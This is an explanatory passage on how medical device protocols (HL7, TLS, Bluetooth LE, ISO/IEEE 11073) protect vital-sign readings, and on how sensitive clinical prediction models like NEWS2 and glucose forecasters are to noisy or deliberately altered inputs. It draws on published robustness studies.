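Much of the data sent between systems inside a hospital is in HL7 version 2 messages, which are lines of text with vertical bars between the fields. One line might give a code for heart rate, the value 142 and the unit. The header gives the name of the sending application, the time, an identifier for the message and, optionally, a sequence number. These fields resemble the ones in the example, but no cryptographic key protects them. Anyone can type the sender's name, and the sequence number lets the receiver notice lost messages but doesn't prevent deliberate changes. The header also has a field called "Security", but the standard doesn't specify how to use it.

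HL7 version 2 therefore depends on whatever carries it. That may be an isolated network, or it may be TLS, the protocol that protects web pages. TLS sets up a connection in two stages. In the opening exchange, the two ends agree on fresh keys, and one or both prove their identity with certificates. After that, TLS puts a tag on every chunk of data and counts the chunks, so a changed, dropped or repeated one fails the check. A chunk recorded in an earlier connection fails too, because the keys have changed. (Version 1.3 has an optional shortcut, for sending data before the opening exchange is complete, that lacks this protection against replay. It is a poor choice for vital signs.)

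TLS protects the order of readings but doesn't check their age. If a gateway stalls and then sends ten minutes of stored heart rates over a working TLS connection, they all pass its integrity checks. Detecting the delay requires comparing the time in the HL7 message with the current time. TLS also protects readings only while they travel over the connection. Even in Dräger's 2024 gateway, which has a protected monitor network, every reading is unencrypted inside the gateway.

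### Bluetooth Low Energy

Most worn sensors use the Bluetooth Low Energy radio standard. Each packet has a 24-bit cyclic redundancy check to detect accidental errors. If the two devices have turned on encryption, a 32-bit tag and a packet counter that is never transmitted together let the receiver detect altered or replayed packets. A blind guess at the tag succeeds about once in four billion tries, and the connection closes after a failure, which limits how many guesses an attacker can make.

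How well Bluetooth protects a reading depends on the security level the manufacturer chooses. The levels range from no security to encryption with a pairing method that resists man-in-the-middle attacks. Two glucose sensors with "Bluetooth" on the box can therefore differ completely in how they treat an altered reading, and a buyer cannot learn from the box which level the manufacturer chose.

The underlying cipher is AES, the most widely used of its kind. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported a better attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, but the result affects no system in use.

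### The ISO/IEEE 11073 family

Unlike HL7 and Bluetooth, which serve many purposes, the ISO/IEEE 11073 standards are specifically for medical devices. One branch, service-oriented device connectivity (SDC), covers equipment around a patient's bed in intensive care or the operating theatre. It is meant to let a ventilator from one manufacturer and a monitor from another exchange data within fractions of a second and without repeated configuration. SDC devices communicate over secure connections, in practice TLS with certificates on both sides, so the station in the earlier example could verify the monitor's identity.

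Part 10700, which the IEEE approved in 2022 and ISO/IEEE (2024) published as an international standard, also warns that implementing the SDC protocol is not enough to show that a combination of devices is safe or secure. The maker of a monitor can describe what the monitor contributes, but an alarm at the central station depends on two products, whose makers may never have been in contact. The monitor might attach a correct tag to each reading, while the station's software displays the reading even if the tag does not match.

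Part 10700 makes each manufacturer responsible for its own product, the system's owner (usually the hospital) for connecting the products, and an administrator for running and maintaining the connected system. Conforming devices state the role they fill, and a device that provides data can allow access only to other conforming devices. The standard also sets requirements for cybersecurity, logging and the network load a device must tolerate. It recommends conforming to further standards in the series for readings, alarms and remote control, so a data sheet that lists only part 10700 indicates conformance only to the base requirements.

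Part 40102 deals with security for both personal devices, such as home glucose meters, and bedside ones. The ISO/IEEE (2022) version sets a baseline of protections at the application layer, so they can apply to the message itself as well as the connection that carries it. This could matter a good deal when a phone relays readings from a home device, since protection of the message can survive the relay. The baseline covers what the US agency NIST and its European counterpart ENISA both ask for, and a table relates it to a common list of threats that starts with spoofing and tampering, here called impersonation and alteration.

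The baseline in 40102 applies only to certain use cases or when certain criteria are met. Its techniques are general so that manufacturers can pick their own algorithms, which makes sense for devices that range from ventilators to patches powered by coin cells. But conformance to 40102 does not establish which algorithm a meter uses, or whether another maker's app could check its tags. Both standards are voluntary unless a regulator or a purchasing hospital requires them. They are also too recent to have shaped much of the equipment now on the wards, since hospitals replace it slowly.

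### How much hospital traffic has this protection

There seems to be no sound figure for 2025 or 2026 on what share of the readings in a typical hospital travel with a tag that the receiver checks. The nearest large survey measured something else.

Forescout, a network security company, examined more than 2.5 million devices on the networks of over 50 healthcare organisations. *Critical Medical Devices Unable to Support PQC Transition* (Coker, 2026) reports that only 6 percent of connected medical devices used SSH software that can support post-quantum cryptography, compared with 16 percent of operational technology and 50 percent of ordinary IT equipment. Post-quantum cryptography uses newer algorithms that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. Forescout also found more than 5,500 systems exposed to the internet, of which 31 percent supported TLS 1.3.

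The 6 percent figure measures readiness for future quantum attacks, so a device in the other 94 percent may still be well protected against present-day threats. The figure also concerns SSH, a tool for logging in to a machine remotely to manage it, and heart rates do not normally travel that way. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Medical devices patients rely on most are least prepared for quantum attacks* that the figure reflects what the software could do and does not establish whether the protection is in use.

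The TLS figure has similar limitations. The exposed systems are about 0.2 percent of the devices in the sample, and they include health records and image archives, which are not sensors. The 69 percent without version 1.3 may well run version 1.2, which also attaches an integrity tag to everything it sends. Forescout chose 1.3 because it is the only version that can use the standardised post-quantum algorithms. For the second step of the argument, whether a device uses TLS at all matters much more than which of these two versions it runs.

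A hospital that wanted its own number could not get it by watching the network alone. Its engineers can see which streams are readable, and a readable stream of vital signs is a bad sign, but they cannot see whether a receiver checks a tag or ignores a failed one. To find out, they would have to ask the manufacturer or test with a spare device away from patients.

### Equipment that cannot be updated

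These protections help only devices that can support them. A monitor from 2004 may lack the memory or processor for modern cryptography, and a manufacturer that no longer supports it will not write the software. Even supported products can face long delays. Pogorelec lists the vendor's release schedule, recertification and hardware replacement as factors that can delay changes to a device's cryptography.

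One way to protect an old monitor is to put a small modern device next to it, which takes the readings over a short cable and adds the tag. The UCLA team's companion for the oximeter was an early version of this idea, but it left the first short hop unprotected. That weakness is acceptable on a ward, because an attacker who could once have been anywhere on the network now has to be at the bedside with access to the cable. Hospitals can also isolate or replace the equipment, and Forescout recommends that they separate whatever they cannot upgrade from the rest of the network.

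The post-quantum deadline is less urgent for the integrity of readings than for the privacy of records. Forescout mainly worries that someone will copy encrypted patient data today and decrypt it when a quantum computer becomes available. That would harm privacy, because diagnoses stay sensitive for decades, but it could not alter a heart rate that a nurse had already acted on. The danger to integrity begins when a forger can break the signatures that devices still accept, and it affects the monitors in use at that time. A monitor bought now could easily still be in use in 2040, so hospitals have reason to ask today whether its maker can change the algorithms later. Deans (2026), in *Eight tech firms back faster quantum-safe encryption. Where should healthcare start?*, puts vendor contracts and the connections between clinical systems at the centre of healthcare's move to quantum-safe encryption.

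On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that unreleased AI models had helped to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reported a day later that neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards. Outsiders therefore cannot yet tell whether the protections described here are weaker, but the news is a reason to prefer devices whose algorithms can be replaced.

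### Keys on a ward

Cryptography protects readings only if the keys are managed well, which is difficult on hospital wards. Monitors travel with patients from emergency to surgery to a general ward, and when they go away for repair, loan units may replace them. If every monitor shares one key, staff can swap them freely, but one stolen monitor compromises all the others. Giving each monitor its own key avoids this, but someone then has to install, record and revoke each key.

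Certificates and signatures have an advantage over shared keys as a hospital grows because they require fewer secret keys. If 400 monitors send readings to five systems that need to check them end to end, a separate shared key for each pairing would mean 2,000 keys. With signatures, each monitor holds one private key, for a total of 400, and the five systems need only the public keys.

Certificates expire and must be renewed. A monitor brought out in an emergency after fourteen months in a storeroom may have an expired certificate. Checking expiry also depends on the device's clock, so if a flat internal battery resets the date, every valid certificate can appear invalid. The need for renewal conflicts with the SDC goal of connecting equipment without recurring configuration. Automatic renewal solves most of the problem, but only for equipment that is switched on and connected.

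Used hospital equipment is commonly resold, and McAfee bought its monitor on eBay. A hospital that uses certificates has to erase the private key before the monitor leaves the building and revoke the certificate. Otherwise, the monitor can still authenticate as the hospital's equipment after someone else owns it.

### What a tag costs in battery

Manufacturers have sometimes given small sensor batteries as a reason for limited protection. The number of bytes that protection adds to a message gives a rough idea of whether this reason is fair, because a radio usually uses more energy to send a byte than a processor uses to compute an authentication tag for it.

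A glucose sensor that reports every five minutes sends 288 messages a day, so a 16-byte authentication tag on each adds a negligible 4.6 kilobytes a day. An ECG patch that takes 250 two-byte samples a second produces 500 bytes a second, and one 16-byte tag per second adds about 3 percent. The overhead becomes excessive only if the designer tags each sample separately, which multiplies the traffic by nine. Grouping the samples avoids this but delays verification by up to a second.

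A common type of digital signature today takes 64 bytes, but the smallest in ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, takes 2,420. A monitor that signed a heart rate every second with ML-DSA would send about 209 megabytes of signatures a day, which is tolerable for a monitor on a cable but too much for a patch. The sensible arrangement, which TLS already follows, is to use signatures once at the start to prove identity and agree on a key, and then a short tag for each reading. But whoever can check a tag can also make one, so readings from a battery-powered sensor will probably still be protected only as far as the phone.

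Battery life is a fair reason not to sign every message, but a weak reason to leave out authentication tags. The exchange that opens a connection uses more energy than the tags do, so designers have a reason to keep connections open or resume them.

### Whether to go silent when a check fails

The hardest objection is that discarding a reading because its tag does not match leaves clinicians with no heart rate for a patient who may be deteriorating. Integrity here conflicts directly with availability, which means that data is there when someone needs it.

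When a Bluetooth Low Energy packet fails its cyclic redundancy check, the sender transmits it again without the user noticing. If the packet passes that check but its authentication tag is wrong, the devices drop the connection. TLS also ends the connection after a bad tag. Dropping the connection is reasonable for a bank, whose customer can log in again, but much less clearly right for a patient monitor.

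How a station should respond to a failed check depends largely on why checks fail. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 failures come from expired certificates, wrong clocks and mismatched software. A station that blanks the screen after each failure would then hide 999 true readings to stop one false one. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be useful. Staff who see this happen weekly will reasonably ask for the check to be turned off. But a station that treats a reading with a failed check like any other does not block the second step, whatever cryptography it uses.

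The solution is probably to treat people and software differently. A person can use a doubtful number, so the station could keep showing it with a clear mark that the check has failed, sound a technical alarm, and prompt a nurse to check the bedside screen and the patient. In McAfee's test the bedside screen was right, so that visit would have resolved the doubt. A monitor should in any case keep measuring and sounding its own bedside alarms when the network check fails, since neither needs the network.

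Software that acts without human review should not receive doubtful readings. Automated insulin systems already have to handle missing glucose values, because worn sensors lose contact, and they generally fall back on a preset background dose. This controls glucose less well than normal automated dosing, but it is far better than dosing on a false reading.

Models that predict deterioration need more care because developers commonly fill a gap in the vital signs with the patient's last known value or a typical one, so a blocked reading may reach the model as a normal reading. The station would have correctly rejected the altered heart rate, but the risk score would still be low. To avoid this, the system has to pass the failed check to the model and distinguish it from a value that nobody measured. The model's output should also show that it is working without a current heart rate.

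## How far a wrong reading should change a prediction, and how far it does

Even good cryptography lets some wrong readings through, because a monitor with a loose electrode attaches a valid authentication tag to a false heart rate. This section considers how much such a reading changes the model's output and whether that change is enough to alter a decision.

A model that warns of deterioration is useful only because its output changes when the vital signs do. If someone changes a heart rate from 112 to 60 in transit and the risk score falls, the score is wrong for that patient, but the model has responded as its developers intended to a heart rate of 60. The model is at fault if its output changes a lot in response to a difference that no clinician would care about. This fault is called fragility, and a test that shows only that a false reading produces a false output does not establish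 it.

### Average change and largest change

Model sensitivity is how much a model's output moves when its input changes. (Medical statisticians use the same word for the share of ill patients that a test catches, which is a different thing and also goes by the name of recall.) There are two common ways to put a number on it. Let $x$ be a patient's readings and $f(x)$ the model's output. The average change under a random error $\varepsilon$ is

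$$S_{\text{avg}}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|f(x+\varepsilon) - f(x)|\,\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many random errors. The largest change within a bound $r$ is

$$S_{\max}(x) = \max_{|\delta| \le r} |f(x+\delta) - f(x)|$$

where $\delta$ is any error no bigger than $r$. The average suits electrical noise and other accidents. The maximum suits a person who can pick the error, and a model can have a small average and a large maximum if only a few unusual errors move it.

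Neither formula accounts for how staff use the output. If they act when it reaches a threshold $t$, an altered reading changes what they do only if it moves the output across $t$. That depends as much on how far the output was from $t$ as on the model's sensitivity.

Choosing the bound $r$ also takes a clinician's judgement, because a large $S_{\max}$ is a sign of fragility when $r$ is 4 heartbeats a minute, but any working model should have one when $r$ is 60.

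### Four heartbeats and an early warning score

NEWS2, the current version of the UK's National Early Warning Score, is simple enough to test by hand. The Royal College of Physicians (2017) designed it so that hospital staff would all judge acute illness the same way. It scores each of six measurements from 0 to 3 and adds 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen. A total of 5 should trigger an urgent review, and 7 an emergency one.

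A patient who breathes 22 times a minute, has an oxygen saturation of 95 percent and a heart rate of 112, and is otherwise normal scores 5 on the College's chart. Breathing 21 to 24 times a minute scores 2, a saturation of 94 or 95 percent scores 1, and a heart rate of 111 to 130 scores 2. A heart rate of 91 to 110 scores 1, so the total would be 4 if the patient's heart rate were 108.

Moving from 4 to 5 points changes the patient's care a good deal. Under the College's *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), a nurse assesses a patient with 4 points and decides whether to do more, and the next check may be four to six hours away. At 5 points the nurse must immediately tell the medical team and ask for an urgent assessment, and checks become at least hourly. A heart rate can easily drift by four beats from one minute to the next, which can be enough to add that point.

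The table shows the results of both formulas for the heart rate. The calculations assume that the reading may be wrong by up to 4 beats per minute in either direction, with every whole-number error in that range equally likely, and that the breathing rate and saturation stay as above.

| True heart rate | True score | Score with the error | Average change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | Always 4 | 0 | 0 |
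| 112 | 5 | 4 in three cases out of nine | 0.33 | 1 |
| 120 | 5 | Always 5 | 0 | 0 |

A small error in a reading usually leaves the NEWS2 score unchanged, but near the edge of a scoring band it can change the score, at some edges by more than one point. One extra breath a minute, from 20 to 21, adds 2 points. A heart rate that drops from 41 to 40 goes from 1 point to 3, and 3 points for a single measurement should prompt a review by a clinician whatever the total.

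The patient's risk does not jump in this way. The College reports that among 2,003 patients with sepsis, 5.5 percent of those who first scored 0 to 4 died within 30 days, compared with 11.3 percent of those who scored 5 or 6. Those are averages over wide groups, and a patient with 4 points is presumably more like one with 5 than like one with 0. But any rule that turns a measurement into a yes or a no needs a threshold, and NEWS2's thresholds are at least explicit. The College also tells staff to escalate care if they are more concerned about a patient than the score would justify.

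A false heart rate of 60 would lower the same patient's score from 5 to 3. This drop is not a sign of fragility, because a patient whose heart rate really had settled to 60 should score 3. Likewise, falsely changing an oxygen saturation from 91% to 97% removes 3 points, as a real improvement should. Making the score less responsive to such changes would also make it worse at recognising whether a patient has recovered.

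NEWS2 also limits the damage from a single wrong reading, because no vital sign can contribute more than 3 points. A patient with a true total of 8 or more will still score at least 5 if any one reading is wrong. Anyone can work this out from the scoring chart. A learned model with a hundred inputs usually has no such guarantee, so its developers have to search for the worst case and may not find it.

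### What random noise does

Some learned models have hard boundaries much like those of NEWS2. A decision tree, for example, predicts through a series of yes-or-no tests on the readings. In *A 65 nm Trustworthy Hypoglycemia Forecasting Engine Achieving 11.3 nJ per Inference*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) say these boundaries make ordinary trees very sensitive to sensor noise. Their chip forecasts low blood sugar 30 minutes ahead with a probabilistic tree, in which a reading near a boundary goes partly down each branch.

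A tree with one question shows the difference. Suppose it forecasts a 90 percent chance of low glucose if the current value is below 80 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre), and 10 percent otherwise. A reading of 79 then gives 90 percent and a reading of 81 gives 10. In the probabilistic version, the chance of taking the upper branch might be

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x-80)/5}}$$

where $x$ is the glucose reading and the 5 sets how gradual the change is. Now 79 gives 54 percent and 81 gives 46, a change one-tenth as large. A fall from 90 to 70 still moves the forecast from about 20 percent to 80. This is the behaviour one wants, with little response to jitter and a large one to a real fall. But if the phone sounds an alarm at 50 percent, it still does so at 79 and stays quiet at 81. Smoothing makes the output less fragile without removing the edge from the decision.

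Cheng and colleagues report that their design was 4.1 to 16.1 times more robust to noise and dropped readings. This ratio is hard to convert into missed warnings because it depends on how poorly the comparison design performed. They also rate neural networks as highly resilient to noise in a qualitative comparison, so they do not claim that only their kind of tree can withstand it. However, resilience to random noise does not ensure resilience to deliberately chosen changes, which can target the worst case, $S_{\max}$, rather than the average, $S_{\text{avg}}$.

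In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) tested noise on two research models that recommend doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Both models used 44 variables from intensive care records. MedDT learned to imitate clinicians' past doses and also used those doses as inputs, while HCT-RL used only the patient's condition.

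Ren and Liao added random noise to creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, but not to blood pressure or the other circulation variables. They chose creatinine because it is irrelevant to the model's output, whereas a model should respond to blood pressure. Their score is a version of $S_{\text{avg}}$, averaged over patients, that measures the change in output as the distance between two pairs of doses. MedDT scored 0.060 and HCT-RL 0.032 over five training runs. On later records from the same Boston hospital, they scored 0.062 and 0.003.

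These numbers have no direct clinical meaning because they combine two drugs into one distance. Ren and Liao also converted them into a relative robustness percentage, on which MedDT scored 97.4 and HCT-RL 100 for the original records. The difference between the models therefore looks nearly twofold as a distance but trivial as a percentage. It is also debatable how irrelevant creatinine is. Kidney failure is part of severe sepsis, and a doctor might reasonably adjust fluids because of it, though the case for ignoring creatinine is stronger when setting a vasopressor dose.

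The bigger limitation of such tests is that the errors they add tend to cancel. Ren and Liao drew a separate random error for each four-hour step. If a model averages ten heart rates and each is off by about 5 beats per minute at random, the average is off by only about 1.6 (5 divided by the square root of 10). If a badly placed sensor makes all ten readings 5 beats too high, the average is also 5 beats too high. Walking or shivering may likewise shift a whole run of readings in the same direction. Motion, faulty sensors, or a person who alters every reading for an hour can therefore change a model's predictions more than a noise test of the same nominal size suggests.

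### Glucose forecasts and the latest reading

A shift in a glucose forecast should be compared with the forecast's usual error on unaltered data. In *From Prediction to Practice*, Namazi and Shakeri (2026) ran seven trained forecasters on records from four clinical trials. The typical error (root mean square error) an hour ahead was between 22 and 35 mg/dL, depending on the model and the trial. A 3 mg/dL shift caused by sensor noise is well within that error, so calling the forecast fragile would be an exaggeration.

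The comparison also included a rule that needs no training and forecasts that glucose will stay at its latest value. Its typical error was 28 to 38, and the best trained model in each trial beat it by only 6 to 8. Every one-unit change in the latest reading changes this rule's forecast by one unit. If the phone receives 162 when the sensor sent 62, the forecast is 100 too high when the patient's glucose hasn't changed. A trained model that also uses the trend could be wrong by more, because one false jump resembles a steep rise.

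More elaborate models may behave in a similar way, and *The Driver-Blindness Phenomenon* (2025) offers a reason. It attributes their reliance on past glucose partly to poor records of everything else. Recorded meal times are often off by 15 to 30 minutes, carbohydrate estimates can be wrong by 20 to 40 percent, and people leave out snacks. A model fitted to such records predicts better by giving them less weight. If this is right, a false meal entry would change many models' forecasts only a little, and a false glucose value would change them a great deal. This is an inference from how the models learn, not a result of altering either input.

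### Models that respond too little, or the wrong way

A model that gives every patient the same risk score has a sensitivity of zero, so it would pass any test of robustness but be useless. Some real models have a milder form of this fault. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues examined whether models that predict death in hospital raise a warning when vital signs become highly abnormal. Most did badly. TechTarget reports that models trained only on patient data failed to recognise about 66 percent of the injuries that could lead to death, and raised no alerts for a dangerously low breathing rate or low blood sugar. They also overrated moderate cases and underrated severe ones.

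For such a model, step three fails for a falsified breathing rate because the model would give the same output with the true one. That doesn't protect the patient, so a low measured sensitivity can't count as a safety feature until someone has checked that the model responds to real danger.

Ren and Liao set patients' lactate to each of 15 levels, from low to very high, and kept every other variable as recorded. Lactate in the blood rises when tissues are short of oxygen, and guidelines for septic shock call for more support as it climbs. HCT-RL raised its recommended treatment by about 10 percent over the range. MedDT instead cut its recommendation by about 15 percent at moderate to high levels, then partly reversed the cut at the extreme.

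Their explanation is that many patients with very high lactate were dying. When doctors moved these patients to comfort care, they withdrew vasopressors, and the records did not show that the goal of care had changed. MedDT learned the pattern as if it were a treatment rule. It was the better model by the usual measure, error in reproducing clinicians' doses, with 0.0098 against 0.0742 for HCT-RL.

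Ren and Liao list changing one variable at a time as a limitation, because real variables move together. That is a fair criticism for physiology, but changing one variable makes the test more realistic for altered readings, because someone who changes a single value as it passes through a gateway produces a patient record with one number inconsistent with the rest.

The insulin results are similar. Namazi and Shakeri simulated adults with type 1 diabetes so that they could change the insulin plan and compare the forecast with the simulated outcome. When they changed the background insulin delivery, six of the seven models predicted the direction of the effect correctly in fewer than one in ten cases. More insulin lowers glucose, but the controller in the training data gives more insulin when glucose is high or rising, so insulin and glucose rose together in the records.

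The seventh model, DLinear, processes each input separately and cannot respond to insulin, so a false insulin record could never change its forecast. It still gave at least 15 minutes' warning of 91.6 percent of low-glucose episodes in one trial, more than any other trained model there. It is therefore a reasonable alarm but useless for guiding doses. On unaltered readings, the forecasting models caught an average of only 49.5 percent of the episodes that began within half an hour of an insulin dose, compared with 67.6 percent of other episodes.

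With a model like MedDT, whose response to lactate is reversed, a falsely high lactate would lower the recommended dose. An altered reading that makes a patient look too ill is therefore not necessarily safer than one that makes the patient look too well, even though a false alarm brings a clinician to the bed. Anyone who wants to predict the effect of an altered value has to test the particular model, because its response may not match medical reasoning.

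### Missing readings and wrong ones

Like ward staff, software can detect a missing reading but not a believable false one. How much this difference matters depends on how the software handles the missing reading. The patient from the NEWS2 example, whose true heart rate is still 112, illustrates this.

| What reaches the software | Score | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | 5 | None needed |
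| Nothing, and the software reports an incomplete score | None | Yes |
| Nothing, and the software fills in a normal value | 3 | Only if it marks the filled value |
| Nothing, and the software repeats the last reading, 112 | 5 | Only if it marks the filled value |
| 80, from a faulty sensor or an altered message | 3 | None |

Filling the gap with a normal value gives the same score as the false 80. Repeating the last value works well for a few minutes, but it hides any deterioration that starts after the signal is lost. The College's web page *The National Early Warning Score* lists separate guidance on what to do about incomplete NEWS2 scores.

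Most published tests of reduced data deal with missing values. Solaiman, Sebastian and Tobden (2026), in *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage*, tested how well a model could predict death in hospital when staff have time for little more than vital signs, as in a mass-casualty incident (MCI). They used the first hour of data from 10,000 emergency patients, 12.1 percent of whom died in hospital. Their best model had an AUROC of 0.809 with all the available data, and the same type of model reached 0.750 with only vital signs and simple bedside observations.

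This decline is modest, as they say. But when they removed any single vital sign, the AUROC dropped to between 0.586 and 0.599, not far above chance. A model with only the breathing rate did slightly better, at 0.602, yet losing one of five measurements should not be worse than losing four. A possible explanation is that the vital-sign set also contained indicators of consciousness and oxygen support, and that the smaller sets lost these along with the named vital sign. Those indicators do rank near the top in the analysis of which inputs mattered most. Whatever the cause, these figures don't fit well with the paper's description of "stable, graceful degradation". Predictions of transfer to intensive care held up much better when a vital sign was missing.

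Solaiman and colleagues tested a milder problem than a sensor failing during use. They trained a new model for each set of inputs, so a model without heart rate had learned to predict without it, unlike a hospital's model that loses heart rate halfway through a shift. They filled gaps with the average value from the training data and deleted implausible values, such as heart rates under 20 or over 250. This is sensible when preparing data, but it means the results contain no information about wrong values, including ones that would pass the filter, such as the false heart rate of 180 that McAfee put on a central station.

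Gaps are also easier to fill in a stored record than in live use. Namazi and Shakeri filled short gaps in the glucose record by drawing a straight line between the readings on either side. A live system cannot do that because it does not yet have the later reading. They also set the insulin dose to zero wherever the record contained none, which is reasonable for research data and usually correct. But when a pump's message goes missing, the zero wrongly indicates that the patient has had no insulin.

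### Reports of faults in machine-learning devices

Mitra and colleagues support their concern about false data injection by noting that over 80 percent of the adverse events reported to the FDA for machine-learning devices involved data acquisition. The figure is accurate but has little to do with altered readings.

The evidence comes from 266 reports about 25 devices, which manufacturers, hospitals and others sent to the FDA's public database between January 2015 and October 2021. In 218 of them (82 percent), the problem was in the data going into the device. In 203 of those 218, the device captured no data at all, usually because of a mechanical or electrical breakdown. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 218. Data problems make up only about 40 percent of the reports on the other devices.

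Faulty input data accounted for 15 reports, under 6 percent of the total. Most of these concerned images. Three concerned oxygen saturation readings from patient monitors, and in two of those the readings were suspected of being too high. Errors in the algorithm were blamed in 25 reports. None of the categories covers deliberate alteration. User errors were rare, at 18 reports, but 10 of them led to harm, while device faults harmed patients in 33 of 248 cases.

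The small number of reported wrong readings is weak evidence that they are rare. A monitor that shows 97 instead of 91 is less likely to be reported than a machine that won't start, because the error may go unnoticed, or a nurse may notice it, move the finger clip and carry on. Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports, and *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions how well the database captures the problems of AI devices. Recall categories are no more specific. MedTech Dive describes a study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which had a total of 182 recalls, most commonly for errors of diagnosis or measurement, a category that can cover both a bad sensor and a bad model.

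The count also left out equipment that contains no machine learning but supplies data to software that does, most commonly blood glucose meters. A report about a faulty meter would therefore not appear among the 266, even if the meter fed a separate dosing app that then recommended the wrong dose.

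## Deliberately chosen alterations: tests on glucose, intensive care and ECG models

A person who alters readings on purpose can search for the change that moves a model's output furthest, and a noise test does not measure the effect of that change. Researchers have run such searches on models that forecast glucose, predict death in intensive care and classify heart rhythms. These experiments are the most direct evidence for step three of the argument, that the model's output moves enough to change a decision. All of them used stored records, so no patient was at risk.

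An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed to make a model go wrong. In a white-box test the attacker knows the model's internal details, including the numbers it learned in training, while in a black-box test the attacker does not.

### Why a chosen error does more than a random one

One measure of how easily a model changes its answer is the robustness margin, the size of the smallest change to the input that does it. The review *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning in Cardiology* (2026) writes that smallest change as

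$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)$$

where $x$ is the patient's readings, $\delta$ a change to them, $\|\delta\|$ the size of the change, and $f$ the model's answer. The patient in the NEWS2 example had a heart rate of 112 and a score of 5. If only the heart rate may change, and the answer of interest is whether the score reaches 5, the margin is two beats a minute, because at 110 the score drops to 4. At a heart rate of 120 the margin is ten beats.

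Margins tend to shrink as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a model adds up $n$ readings, each with a weight of size $w$, and every reading is wrong by $e$. If the errors go up or down at random, most cancel and the total moves by about $we\sqrt{n}$. If someone picks the direction of each error so that they all push the total the same way, it moves by $wen$, $\sqrt{n}$ times as far.

$\sqrt{n}$ is about 2.4 for six vital signs, about 30 for 19 measurements over 48 hours (912 numbers), and about 87 for half a minute of ECG at 250 samples a second (7,500 numbers). Neural networks are more complicated than a sum, but the comparison suggests why an ECG model can pass a noise test and still fail when someone chooses the errors. It also suggests that invisible changes are less of a concern for a score with six inputs.

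### Glucose forecasts from false high readings

In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024) simulated an attacker who could change only the readings from a continuous glucose monitor. The attacker tried to make a model forecast high glucose for a patient whose glucose was normal or low. An app that relied on this forecast might recommend insulin the patient did not need.

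The records came from OhioT1DM, a public dataset, and covered six people with type 1 diabetes for eight weeks each. Each person had about 10,000 readings for training the model and 2,500 for testing it, taken roughly five minutes apart. The team was interested in a commercial app whose algorithm is confidential, so they substituted a public neural network that uses past glucose, insulin doses, meals and other records. They tested seven versions of it, six trained on one patient each and one trained on all six patients. Before the team altered any readings, the typical forecast error was about 18 mg/dL.

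In this black-box test, the attacker did not know the network's structure or training data. The attacker could read the meal entries, insulin doses and finger-prick values on the patient's phone but could not change them. The false glucose values had to be between 125 and 499 mg/dL in the fasting setting and between 180 and 499 mg/dL in the after-meal setting. The team counted glucose above the lower limits as high, and 499 mg/dL was the highest reading in the dataset.

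Elnawawy and colleagues present this as an attack on the Bluetooth link between sensor and phone, relying on weaknesses that other researchers had published. Their experiment used stored records, with no sensor, phone or radio. It therefore assumes that steps one and two succeed and tests only how the model responds.

The table shows the share of readings for which the model forecast high glucose after the alteration. The results varied considerably between patients.

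| True reading | Setting | Lowest share for any patient | Highest share for any patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting | 67.4% | 100.0% |
| Normal | After a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low | Fasting | 72.4% | 100.0% |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0% | 100.0% |

These shares are weak evidence that the models are fragile. The false readings were themselves high, so a model that treats its inputs as accurate should forecast high glucose. The simplest forecasting rule, that glucose will stay at its latest value, would do so almost every time and score about 100 percent in every row. By that standard, some of the neural networks were fairly robust to the false readings. After meals, the least affected patient's network forecast high glucose for fewer than half of the false values, presumably because the earlier readings still influenced the forecast.

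The alterations were also large. Elnawawy and colleagues describe this kind of attack as making slight changes, but a true reading of 100 mg/dL had to rise by at least 25 mg/dL in the fasting setting and by at least 80 after a meal. A low reading of 65 had to rise by at least 60 when fasting and 115 after a meal. The model's ordinary error is 18 mg/dL, and a sensor that was wrong by 80 would be faulty. A test for fragility would have to keep the changes within the sensor's normal error and check whether the forecast still changed greatly.

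For step three, though, the forecast is wrong whether the model is fragile or simply reflects its input. The distinction does matter when choosing a remedy, because a model trained to disregard sudden rises would also miss real ones, such as those after a large meal. Protection against this sort of alteration has to come mostly from outside the model, from an authentication tag or a second measurement.

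The percentages also do not estimate $p_3$, the chance that the output moves enough to change a decision. In the fasting setting, they count forecasts of 130 and 400 mg/dL as equally successful because both are above the threshold, although the two would probably lead to very different doses. Ordinary error may also account for part of the fasting figures, since with a typical error of 18 mg/dL, a true reading of 115 can produce a forecast above 125 without any interference. The forecast error in mg/dL is more informative. It rose in both settings and was consistently larger after meals, because the false values had to be higher, even though the share of high forecasts was smaller.

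Elnawawy and colleagues suggested that a rich history had made some patients' models harder to mislead. The following year, *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) added six more patients from an earlier release of the same dataset and grouped three of the twelve as less vulnerable. Two of those three had the highest ratios of normal to abnormal glucose readings in their unaltered records.

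A plausible explanation is that a model trained on data in which high glucose often stays high may treat a false high value as real, while one trained mostly on normal glucose may predict a quick return to normal. If so, people with poorly controlled diabetes would be the easiest to mislead, and they may also depend most on the software. But twelve patients are too few to establish this, and the grouping does not hold for every kind of error. The patient whose low readings were hardest to pass off as high after meals, at 28.0 percent, was in the more vulnerable group.

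### Intensive care records

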